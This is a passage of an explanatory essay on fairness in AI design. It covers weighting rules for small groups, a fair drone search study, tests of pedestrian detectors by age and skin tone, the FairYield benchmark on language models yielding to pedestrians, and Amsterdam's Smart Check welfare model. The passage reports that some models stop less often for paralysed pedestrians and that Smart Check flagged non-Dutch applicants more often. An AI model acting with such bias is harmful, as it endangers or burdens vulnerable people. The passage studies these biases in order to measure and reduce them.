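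The result depends heavily on the size of the group. With the same benefits per person, B wins on the plain total if at least 17 of the 100 people have impaired speech, and at g = 1 it wins if at least eight do. If only one person does, g must be just over 3 for B to win. A team can therefore adopt priority weighting in good faith and find that it never changes a decision about a small group. The square root, which papers on fair algorithms sometimes give as an example of priority weighting, corresponds to g = 0.5 and is weaker still.

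The result also depends on what the team counts as being worse off. The calculation so far includes only what people get from the system, but a rule about badly-off people should arguably be based on their lives as a whole. Suppose that the 95 start at a level of 20 and the five start at 2. Design A brings them to 30 and 4, design B brings them to 29 and 9, and B wins even at g = 1. On this view, a rich user whom the system serves badly may have a weaker claim than a poor user whom it serves adequately.

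The main objection to priority weighting is that nobody knows the right value of g. The formula also requires measuring benefits on a scale that allows comparison between people, which teams rarely have. A team can avoid some of the false precision by reporting the point at which the decision changes. Most people have no opinion about whether g should be 1.4 or 1.6, but they can discuss whether 95 people should each give up one unit so that five can each gain five.

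#### Helping the worst-off first

Maximin selects the design whose worst-off person does best, which here is B. It comes from Rawls, who argued that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the people who are worst off. Machine-learning engineers apply a similar idea when they train a model to improve results for the group it serves worst.

Harsanyi objected that maximin ignores everyone except the worst off. Under this rule, a design that gave all 100 people 2.1 would beat design A, although 95 people would each lose 7.9 so that five could each gain 0.1. Rawls can partly answer this objection because he meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for every choice within it. A product team that applies the principle to a design cannot give that answer. The team also has to measure accurately how the worst-off group fares, which is difficult with five people.

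#### A guaranteed minimum

A team can instead guarantee everyone a minimum and allow trade-offs only above it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that people have enough, not that they have the same amount. In John Skorupski's version, the best option is the one with the greatest total among those that meet the minimum. If the minimum is 2 or less, both designs qualify and A wins on the total. If it is above 2 and no more than 7, only design B qualifies. If it is 8, neither does, and the team has to find a third design or abandon the project.

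One objection to a minimum is that someone has to draw the line, and a person just below it then gets absolute priority over a person just above it. The rule also permits any amount of inequality once everyone has enough. Even so, a minimum is probably the best starting point for most design teams. They can test whether a system meets it, and the law already sets some minimums. The affected people can help define "enough", for instance how often a voice system can misunderstand someone before they give up on it.

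#### Equal outcomes and levelling down

Egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself. The gap between the groups is 8 under design A and 2 under design B, so on this view B is better. A design C that gives everyone 2 has no gap, so a rule based only on equality would rank it above both. Compared with A, though, the 95 would each lose eight units and the five would gain nothing.

Parfit's levelling-down objection is that if equality is valuable in itself, then making some people worse off and nobody better off would be an improvement in at least one respect. Many people find that absurd. Larry Temkin, who defends equality, accepts the implication. In his view equality is one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one way and still much worse overall. Priority weighting avoids the problem because lowering anyone's benefit always lowers W.

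A softer rule subtracts a penalty for inequality from the total. If the penalty is α times the gap, B beats A once α exceeds about 12, but C beats B only when α exceeds 345. A team that sets α between these values therefore chooses B, the better design for the five people, without levelling down.

The way the team writes the formula can hide another choice, which is how much weight each person gets. *Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) gives a version that adds the benefits of two parties and subtracts the penalty. If the team puts group averages into it, A scores 10 + 2 = 12 and B scores 9 + 7 = 16, so B wins even with no penalty. Averaging by group gives each person with impaired speech 19 times the weight of anyone else. The team may want that weighting, but it should know that it is using it.

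### The disaster-mapping robot

Brandão and colleagues use census data to simulate how such rules would apply to a drone that looks for survivors after a disaster in Oxford, England. The drone leaves a base in the city centre and can travel only a limited distance before it has to return, so searching one district means leaving another for later.

An obvious plan is for the drone to thoroughly search the crowded streets around the base. More than half of the people it finds this way are between 20 and 24, although that age group makes up only about 15% of the city, because the centre is full of students. Older people tend to live further out and are more scattered. The plan unintentionally puts students first because of where the base is and because the aim is to find many people quickly.

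In *Fair navigation planning*, Brandão (2020) points to the accepted principle in disaster medicine of helping the people most at risk first. A healthy student can probably survive longer without help than a frail person of eighty, so a search that finds the most people may not save the most lives.

Brandão and colleagues then searched for routes on which the drone would find as many people as possible and the ages of those found would match the ages of the whole population (demographic parity). The search produced a Pareto front, a set of routes where improving on one goal means doing worse on the other. On these routes, people between 20 and 24 made up 17% to 22% of those found.

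The loss in efficiency depended on how far the planner went towards fairness. One of the fairer routes found about 33,000 people, slightly more than the obvious plan, because it passed through busy neighbourhoods of older residents as well as student areas. The first big improvement in fairness therefore involved no loss of efficiency. Each further improvement meant finding fewer people, and no route matched the city's age distribution exactly. A team that assumes fairness always reduces efficiency might never look for the improvements that don't.

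Matching the population is still a weaker goal than putting the people most at risk first, because a drone that finds older people in proportion to their numbers gives them no priority. To prioritize them, the planner would need a target above their share of the population, or weights that reflect each person's risk. Brandão and colleagues include such targets among their definitions, but their main experiment doesn't use one.

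Under a fairness rule that aimed for equal numbers of men and women, the planner found fewer of both than when it aimed to match the city's actual ratio. This goes beyond ordinary levelling down, since both groups lost. The planner also could not get close to equal numbers from every age band or ethnic group, because the city's population is too uneven.

Another failure came from a technical shortcut. Standard route planners add up a separate score for each place along the way, but the balance of ages depends on the whole route. Brandão and colleagues tried scoring each place by how closely its residents resembled the city as a whole, and the resulting route was twice as far from parity. A street where mostly pensioners live scores poorly on this measure, so the planner tends to route the drone elsewhere, even when a visit would balance a route full of students. The planner could guarantee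 the best route by the substitute score, which might give its users false confidence.

The paper's formula for maximin has a similar weakness. It maximises the smallest group's share of the people found, which can rise even when fewer people from that group are found. Suppose one route finds 1,000 young people and 100 old people, and another finds 100 young and 50 old. Old people make up 9% of those found on the first route and 33% on the second, so the formula ranks the second higher, although it finds half as many old people. A safer version would compare each group's chance of being found.

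Fixing one imbalance can also leave others in place. When Brandão and colleagues optimised the route for ethnicity, it remained skewed by age and gender. None of these rules can help people who are missing from the data. A census records where people live, so it is a poor guide to where they are at noon on a weekday, and it may omit people in informal housing.

### Who may set the weights

A vote between designs A and B would show how many people prefer each design, but not how much each person stands to gain or lose. If everyone votes for the design that serves them best, A wins by 95 to 5, and it would win by the same margin if it gave the five people nothing at all. The winning design can also have the lower total benefit. With 20 people in the smaller group and the same benefits per person, A has a total of 840 and B a total of 860, but A still wins by 80 to 20. A small group that loses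 this vote will probably lose later votes too.

Designers often set the weight given to each group's interests without noticing, for example by choosing average error as the measure of success. They know which trade-offs are technically possible, but nobody has authorised them to decide how much one group owes another, and they work for an organisation that has its own interests. Instead of making that decision themselves, they can show the options and the points at which the decision changes. Brandão and colleagues propose this for the drone, so that emergency responders can see the trade-off when they choose a route.

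Under IEEE 7000, senior managers play a central part in ranking values. Value-based engineering calls for them to endorse their priorities publicly, so critics at least have someone to hold responsible. But a start-up's chief executive also answers to investors, and the people whose interests rank last usually cannot remove the executive.

Affected groups know best how a failure harms them, and the survey of welfare claimants showed how badly other people can guess. This is a good reason to give these groups a leading role in setting the minimum, but a weaker reason to let them set every weight, because they have a stake in the answer and other vulnerable groups may be competing for the same budget.

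Elected bodies have the best claim to decide how much some citizens should give up for others, at least for public systems. They can also pay for a better design, which may remove the conflict. They decide by majority, but they usually have to debate in public, and in many countries courts can strike down a decision that violates a minority's rights. However, they rarely look at technical details. A legislature may approve a system for detecting welfare fraud without discussing how many wrongful investigations are acceptable.

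Niek Mouter and colleagues in the Netherlands developed participatory value evaluation, a method that involves the wider public in such decisions. Participants take the position of a policymaker. They see a set of options, the effects of each and a limit such as a fixed budget, and recommend a combination within that limit. Researchers then estimate from these choices how much weight people give to each effect. In 2020 nearly 30,000 people in the Netherlands used the method to advise on which coronavirus restrictions the government should relax first.

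The method gives more information than a vote because participants have to consider what would be lost under their recommendation. For the voice-controlled system, they could divide a fixed number of engineering hours between general accuracy and recognition of impaired speech. Someone who accepted a loss of one unit for each of the 95 so that the five could gain five units each would be valuing each unit gained at least 3.8 times as much as each unit lost.

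But the organisers choose the options and describe their effects, and they can leave out the effect that matters most to a small group. As with any survey, they also need to recruit enough members of that group to report its answers separately. If those answers differ from everyone else's, somebody still has to decide how much each set should count.

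## Testing whether the system works worse for some groups

Once a team has set its priorities, it has to test whether the system meets them. Disaggregated testing means reporting a system's results for each group separately as well as the overall average. Suppose the software in a driverless car fails to detect 5% of adults and 25% of children, and children make up 3% of the pedestrians in the test. The average miss rate is 5.6%, which is so close to the rate for adults that it doesn't reveal the problem with children.

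Researchers have run several tests of whether driverless cars work worse for some groups of pedestrians. A car has to detect a person, predict where that person will go and decide whether to stop, and it can perform worse for some groups at any of these stages. Most of the tests measure detection. In Treviranus's account of a wheelchair moving backwards, the fault was in the prediction, so testing detection would not have revealed it.

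### How to run the test

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors (programs that find people in camera images) on 8,311 street photographs from Europe and the United States. Their procedure is worth studying, partly because its weaknesses are easy to see.

A team first has to choose which groups to compare. Li and colleagues compared people by sex, age and skin tone, partly because annotators can recognise these traits in pictures taken from a car. They left out disability because they considered it too hard to identify consistently. Many disabilities are hard to identify in pictures, but a wheelchair or a white cane is visible. It is better to start with the people the team has reason to worry about, including those it found through consultation, and then find or take pictures of them.

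Two annotators independently labelled pedestrians' sex and age, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, so the labels are reliable. But the age labels don't distinguish old people from other adults, so the test can't show whether detectors miss old people more often. The annotators also labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall in the picture and mostly unobstructed, which excludes people such as a child half hidden behind a parked car.

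The team then calculates the miss rate, the share of people present whom the detector fails to detect:

miss rate = people missed / (people detected + people missed).

Testers compare the box that a detector draws around each person with one that a human drew around the same person. Li and colleagues counted a person as detected if the area shared by the two boxes was more than 50% of the total area they covered together. One detector, Faster R-CNN, missed 154 of the 591 children in the photographs (26%) and 5% of the adults.

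Detectors give each box a confidence score, and the miss rate also depends on how high a score engineers require before the car acts on the box. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found that a detector called ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when they counted every box, and 61% when they counted only boxes with a score of at least 0.75. Gaps between groups also change with the minimum score, so a test should use the same minimum as the car.

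A gap between two groups can arise by chance. Li and colleagues therefore calculated how likely a gap of the observed size would be if both groups had the same true miss rate, and called the gap significant if that probability was below 5%. False alarms become more likely as a team makes more comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one is 64% even if the system treats everyone alike. The team should write down which groups it is most worried about before it looks at the results, and run a second test if it finds a gap for any other group.

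Finally, the team checks combinations of factors, such as gender and lighting. Averaged over all the photographs, the detectors missed 21.5% of women and 20.3% of men, a difference that was not significant. In daylight there was almost no difference. At night, however, they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the gap was significant for six of the eight detectors. Comparing women with men and day with night separately would not have revealed this.

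### Who the detectors overlook

The best-known early test, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), compared how well detection models found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians in a large American set of driving images. It grouped the pedestrians using a scale that dermatologists developed to predict sunburn, and scored eight models by average precision, which rewards finding people without raising false alarms. When a model's box had to overlap the human-drawn one by 75%, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. When 50% was enough, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The models found both groups about equally well, but placed their boxes less exactly around darker-skinned people.

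To explain the gap, Wilson and colleagues first excluded people who were partly hidden, but the gap remained. The training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so they also trained a detector with mistakes on darker-skinned people counted three times as much. Its scores under the strict rule rose for both groups, but the gap narrowed only from 6.3 points to 5.1.

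The study's main comparison included only 100 darker-skinned people. By the study's own estimate, a score based on so few people is accurate only to within about 17 points, which is more than the gap it found. The gap appeared in all eight models, but they were all tested on the same 100 people, so the same unusual pictures could have affected every result. The study also reports the pattern in the larger set of training images, which is somewhat better evidence.

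Also in 2019, Martim Brandão tested 24 detectors on photographs he had labelled by age and sex. According to the abstract in *Robots, safety, and bias*, a list of publications by the Civic and Responsible AI research group, all 24 missed children more often than adults. The differences between men and women were not significant.

Using newer detectors and more pictures, the 2023 test by Li and colleagues confirmed the result for children. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The difference is 20.14 percentage points, which the paper describes as a miss rate "20.14% higher". In relative terms, the detectors were 85% more likely to miss a child than an adult.

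| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

The table shows why a team should report the miss rate for each group as well as the gap between groups. MGAN has the smallest gap of these four detectors, yet it misses far more children than Faster R-CNN. A buyer who chose by the gap alone would put more children at risk. Faster R-CNN is the safest of the four for both adults and children, but it still misses children five times as often as adults.

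Children's size probably explains much of the difference, since a smaller person fills fewer pixels and detectors struggle with small objects. That doesn't make the gap less dangerous. Li and colleagues also checked whether the shortage of children in their test photographs could have produced the gap. They randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test, and the gap barely changed. But removing adults at random should not affect how often a detector misses the remaining ones. Testing whether a shortage of children in the training data causes the gap would require retraining the detectors with more images of children.

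In 2025, Khoshkdahan and colleagues used 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities to test how posture and hidden body parts affected eight detectors. Human annotators had already marked 17 points on each body, and a program used the angles between them to classify the legs as together or apart. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people whose legs were together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in a walking posture. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, and 3.0 points more often than people facing the car. The side view matters most for safety because people crossing in front of a car are typically side-on to it.

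In a sample this large, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the researchers also reported Cohen's h, which measures the size of a gap regardless of sample size. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, and the average for leg posture was 0.16. Hidden body parts made more difference. The miss rate was about 21 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was out of sight, compared with 12 points for a joint in the arm or shoulder and 5 points for part of the face. This may put wheelchair users at greater risk of being missed, because a parked car can easily hide their legs, but the researchers did not label wheelchair users and so could not check.

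### Why the findings on skin tone differ

Li and colleagues found average miss rates of 30.2% for lighter-skinned people and 29.7% for darker-skinned people, which seems to contradict the 2019 study by Wilson and colleagues. Most of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured detection. Li and colleagues counted a person as detected at 50% overlap, and Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no gap at that level. Li and colleagues also took their 3,513 skin-tone labels from the training images that Wilson's team had labelled.

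The right measure depends on how the car uses the box. A rough box may be enough to brake for someone straight ahead, but judging how far away a person is, or whether she has stepped off the kerb, requires a more exact one. The 2019 result is therefore a reason to test whether the accuracy of distance and position estimates differs by skin tone. It is weak evidence that cars fail to detect darker-skinned people, although others often cite it that way. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, for instance, cite it for lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light, but Wilson's team found higher scores for darker-skinned people in the night-time images, from a sample of 15.

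The 2023 average also hides differences between the eight detectors. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by a statistically significant 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. Three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, but those differences were not significant. A company therefore has to test the detector it uses, because the average may not reflect how that detector performs.

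Results from a related task can't replace testing the system itself. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) tested face-detection programs on 16,256 images and found notably worse results for Black people. Leaving Black people out of the training data increased the disparity more than leaving out any other ethnic group. Skin tone matters less in pedestrian detection, possibly because a pedestrian detector can also use clothes and the outline of the body, while a face detector has little information besides the face.

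### Cars on the road

The studies tested research detectors. Li and colleagues note that the Chinese driving platform Apollo uses a detector from the same family as YOLOX, so the research has some relevance to practice. But a commercial car may combine cameras with radar and laser sensors, and its cameras capture a person in many successive images, so it could miss a child in one image and still avoid hitting the child. The studies identify groups that a manufacturer should test for, but they don't measure how often a particular car overlooks those groups.

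Injury records come closer to that. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars drove about 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It calculates that average human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the same distance, which makes Waymo's rate 95% lower. Quartz (2026) reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians over more than 220 million miles. It also reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. An earlier Waymo analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer injury crashes for pedestrians and 82% fewer for each of cyclists and motorcyclists.

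This is strong evidence that the cars are safer for pedestrians as a whole, and it is based on injuries instead of boxes in photographs. But each of these figures combines all pedestrians, and a small group can fare very differently. Suppose wheelchair users make up one in every 100 pedestrians whom human drivers injure. If the driverless cars injured 94% fewer of the other 99 and as many wheelchair users as before, the total would fall from 100 to about 7. The company could truthfully report a 93% reduction even though wheelchair users were no safer. There is no sign that this is happening, but the overall figure cannot rule it out.

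Children have received more attention from regulators. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) describes the resulting federal investigation as the second recent one into how the company's cars behave near children. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the company said that the car detected the child and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. That comparison comes from Waymo's own model and starts from the moment the child appeared, so it does not show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 miles per hour past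 double-parked cars at school drop-off time. Measuring how often the system fails to detect children would not show that either, because the car did detect this child.

### Whether the car decides to stop

In one American study, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for a driver to let them cross. Some engineers want to use general-purpose language models to help drive cars, because these models contain a lot of information about unusual situations that nobody has programmed a car to handle. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairYield, a benchmark that tests whether these models have the same biases as human drivers when yielding to pedestrians.

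For models that read text, the researchers compared scenarios identical except for the pedestrian's described traits. They started with photographs taken from cars, each showing a single pedestrian, and kept those in which the person was close and had begun to cross by the next frame. A model described each scene in up to five sentences. The researchers removed any mention of the pedestrian's sex and discarded descriptions that implied the driver had to stop, which left 3,157 scenes. They then produced many versions of each scene by adding a trait, such as "wheelchair user", "elderly" or "Muslim", or a pair of traits. The model under test had to decide whether the car should stop. Since nothing else changed, any difference in the answers must come from the added words.

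Qwen-3, a small Chinese model, treated groups most unequally. Its median stop rate across groups was about 70%, but it stopped for "paralysed" pedestrians in only 10% of cases. Its other low rates among disabilities were for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD. Its rates for "able-bodied" and "nondisabled" pedestrians were among the highest. It stopped for 61% of women. Its rates were also very low for some combinations of sex with disability, ethnicity or age.

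The other three models stopped nearly every time, and the differences were smaller. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of pedestrians described as paralysed and for at least 99.6% of those with every other disability label. It therefore failed to stop for 5% of the first group and at most 0.4% of the others, a failure rate more than twelve times as high. Mistral stopped less often for several groups defined by disability or age. GPT-4o, an older and much larger OpenAI model, stopped at high rates for all groups, with a few significant differences of about half a percentage point. All four models stopped less often for "paralysed" pedestrians.

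That result may have an innocent explanation. The scenes describe a person who is starting to cross, and a model may treat "paralysed" as a sign that the person cannot be moving into the road. This would be an error, since many paralysed people cross roads in wheelchairs every day, and the car would still fail to stop. It also would not explain the low rates for people with ADHD.

Part of Qwen-3's behaviour may also have little to do with the traits themselves. The model stopped in 92% of cases when the scene gave no information about sex, more often than for either men or women, so adding a sentence about the pedestrian may in itself make it stop less often. Comparing "paralysed" with "able-bodied" is therefore fairer than comparing "paralysed" with no label, because both versions contain an added trait.

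Testing with photographs requires another method, because nobody can photograph the same instant twice with a different pedestrian. Yoldas and colleagues used a method they call a self-consistency test. They first asked an image model whether the pedestrian intended to cross, and whether stopping was necessary and sufficient for the person to cross safely. They kept the photographs for which the model answered yes. They then asked the same model separately whether the car should stop, and to guess the pedestrian's sex, age, ethnicity and other traits. If the model is consistent, its answer about stopping should not depend on its guesses about the pedestrian.

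The models stopped at different rates depending on how they classified a person's skin tone, gender or race. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classified as having fair white skin and none of those it classified as having dark skin. Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35% of the people it classified as women and 28% of those it classified as men. Other results do not match the prejudices of human drivers. SPHINX, for example, stopped for 20% of the people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white.

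But the overall rates are more alarming than the gaps. In scenes where the model had just answered that the car needed to stop, the median stop rate ranged from 30% for the best image model to 1% for the worst. None of these models could safely drive a car, whatever the pedestrian looked like. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that this test is less reliable than the one with written scenes. If a model classifies people as darker-skinned more often in badly lit photographs and also stops less often in bad light, the test would record the effect of lighting as a difference between skin tones.

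FairYield has other limits. Apart from GPT-4o, the models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, chosen partly because a car might have to run its model on board, and much stronger models now exist. Each test was a single question about a description or a still picture, with no real driving and none of the separate braking systems a car might have. The results therefore show that a general-purpose model can have a fault that could make a car drive past paralysed people, but not that any car on the road does this. They also show that a team can look for the fault with little effort before a car is driven.

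The researchers suggest removing information about people's traits before the model decides, because on average the models stopped more often without it. They also found that the model that wrote the descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's sex in 258 scenes without being asked, so such information can slip in unnoticed. Removing it makes sense for religion or ethnicity but less sense for disability, because a car can use the information that a pedestrian is blind or slow to leave more room and wait longer. GPT-4o refused to guess people's traits from photographs, which protects against misuse but made the second test impossible.

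### How many people a test needs

The smaller a group is, the harder it is to show that a system fails it. Suppose a detector misses 10% of most pedestrians and 15% of wheelchair users. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

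n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If wheelchair users are 1% of pedestrians, a car that simply records whoever passes has to record about 68,000 people to find 680 of them. The team would then have far more people in the other group than it needs, and taking account of this brings the requirement down to about 400 wheelchair users, or 40,000 recordings. Wilson and colleagues used a more cautious method for their own measure and concluded that a five-point gap would take 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people to confirm.

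Groups quickly get smaller when factors are combined. Two sexes, three age bands, wheelchair use or not, and day or night give 24 combinations, and the recordings may include no women over 70 using wheelchairs at night.

A test that includes too few people from a group can miss a real gap in how well the system works for them. Li and colleagues report that in rain, three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors no longer showed a statistically significant bias against children, and they suggest that rain may reduce bias. But across all eight detectors, the average gap was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 points in dry weather. Judging from the percentages, the rainy photographs probably contained only about 20 children, too few for even a large gap to be statistically significant. A finding of "no significant difference" in a safety report is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the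 size of the smallest group.

A test with no failures also needs careful interpretation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a team that has seen no failures can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. If the car handles 30 crossings by wheelchair users without a failure, it might still fail in one crossing out of ten. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 crossings, the team needs about 3,000 crossings without a failure.

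### Finding wheelchair users to test with

A team should recruit wheelchair users deliberately, because waiting for them to pass by is inefficient. Including 680 wheelchair users then takes 680 recordings, rather than 68,000 recordings of passers-by. When the team calculates an overall average, it has to weight the group by its true share of the population. It also has to ask for consent, because its files will now record who is disabled.

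Existing images of wheelchair users are of limited help for this testing. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, note that earlier image sets record only that a wheelchair is present, although chairs differ greatly in shape and in how people propel them. They published 467 images labelled by type of chair, viewpoint, lighting and other features. Models classified the chairs well in clear images and worse in strongly blurred ones. The study aimed to help vehicles accommodate different chairs, and it did not test whether a car detects the person. The images also come from only 192 capture groups. A tester learns less from several pictures of one chair than from the same number of pictures of different chairs, so a team should measure the size of its test set by the number of people in it.

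The claim that driverless cars fail to recognise wheelchair users is made more often than it is tested. *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim from earlier writing and reports an eye-tracking experiment with 1,272 people. Participants who looked at scenes involving driverless cars paid less attention to people with reduced mobility than to other groups, even though most endorsed fairness as a value. A laboratory experiment with data scientists supported the result. These findings don't show whether a car's software recognises wheelchair users, but they are a good reason not to rely on developers to notice when wheelchair users are missing from a test.

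Simulation lets testers run thousands of trials even for groups with too few members to provide that many. They can repeat a street crossing with a walking adult, a child and a wheelchair user, keeping the street and the light the same, without anyone getting hurt. In a 2025 study by Evans, Leonetti and Brandão, a simulated assistive robot performed differently for people with different waist measurements. Unbalanced training was one cause, but some bodies were also harder for the robot to assist, so more varied training might not remove the whole gap.

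A simulation contains only what someone thought to include, and a developer may never think of a wheelchair that travels backwards. Artificial images can also look unnatural, which is why Li and colleagues avoided them in their test, and realistic movement is even harder to simulate.

Wheelchair users can identify hazards that a developer doesn't know to test for. Boess, Hiemstra-van Mastrigt and colleagues (2026), in *Wheelchair pedestrians assert participation and normality but compensate more for mobility barriers*, interviewed 11 wheelchair users in the Netherlands and accompanied six at a crossing without traffic lights. Participants described seeing the road from a low position, having trouble controlling their speed, and the risk of getting trapped. Developers should therefore test the car with a chair that emerges from behind a parked van, one that rolls off a ramp faster than its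 user intended, and one that stops halfway across because a wheel has caught. Eleven people are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but their accounts show that a test using only chairs that move smoothly straight across an empty road is too easy.

A sensible programme would start with such interviews, then film wheelchair users moving as they normally do, away from traffic. Engineers can reproduce those movements thousands of times in simulation and repeat the most dangerous ones on a closed track with a dummy in a motorised chair. Before testing, the team should set the minimum performance it will guarantee for each group, including how many crossings the system must complete without a failure.

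## Choosing a measure of fairness: Amsterdam's welfare check

Before a team can set a minimum standard for each group, it has to decide which errors to count. This is fairly simple for a driverless car, because failing to detect a pedestrian is plainly dangerous. The choice was harder for the city of Amsterdam when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which new welfare applications its investigators should examine. Such a model can harm people by selecting their applications, and the city had to choose among several reasonable ways to compare that harm between groups. These can give opposite answers about the same model.

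Outsiders know an unusual amount about Smart Check. The city gave journalists its models and documents, and ran the journalists' tests on personal data it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests and their results. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the people who built the system and those who opposed it.

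### What the city built

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. The investigation may also delay the payment. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, provided figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In such cases, he said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

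The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and outperform its caseworkers. One internal document projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid inputs that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postal codes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each input affected the score. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

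The city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes the flag as advice. One employee would check whether the application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would decide on the claim. These checks could stop a wrongful flag from leading to a wrongful rejection, but by then an innocent applicant might already have gone through an investigation.

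The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. The model learned from earlier investigators' judgements, and the city admitted that their labels were open to subjective interpretation. The cases were also unrepresentative, since more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

This second problem affects what a score means. Suppose exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation, 7% of real applications do, and the model's scores were accurate probabilities for the training cases. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27 to 1, in the training data. Multiplying these by the odds among real applications, 0.07/0.93, gives about 0.096 to 1, or a probability of roughly 9%. On these assumptions, about nine in ten applications that only just crossed the threshold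 would be flagged by mistake.

### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports published the results of the city's original model separately for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. A flag from the model counts as wrongful here if a human reviewer judged that the application did not need investigating.

| Measure | What it asks | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
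| Share flagged | What share of the group does the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Among people it should not flag, what share does it flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | Among people it flags, what share should it not have flagged? | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

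Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, 137 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore wrongly flagged more often, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

Among applicants whose applications were in order, the model flagged 44% of those who were non-Dutch and 26% of those who were Dutch. By this measure, it appeared to discriminate against non-Dutch applicants. Among flagged applicants, however, the Dutch were more likely to be innocent, so investigating them was more likely to waste time and bother someone who had done nothing wrong. Either group could therefore cite a correct figure to show that the model was unfair to them.

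### Why the measures disagree

The explanation is the base rate, p, the share of a group whose applications really deserve investigation. The published figures imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. These rates are far higher than a city would expect among ordinary applications and resemble those in the training data, so they don't measure how often either group makes mistakes or commits fraud.

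Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of deserving cases that the model flags. In a group of N people, it correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the wrong share of all flags, so for every correct flag there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrongful flags. Dividing that number by the (1 − p) × N people whom the model should not flag gives the false positive rate (FPR):

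FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR.

For non-Dutch applicants this is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44%. For Dutch applicants it is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26%.

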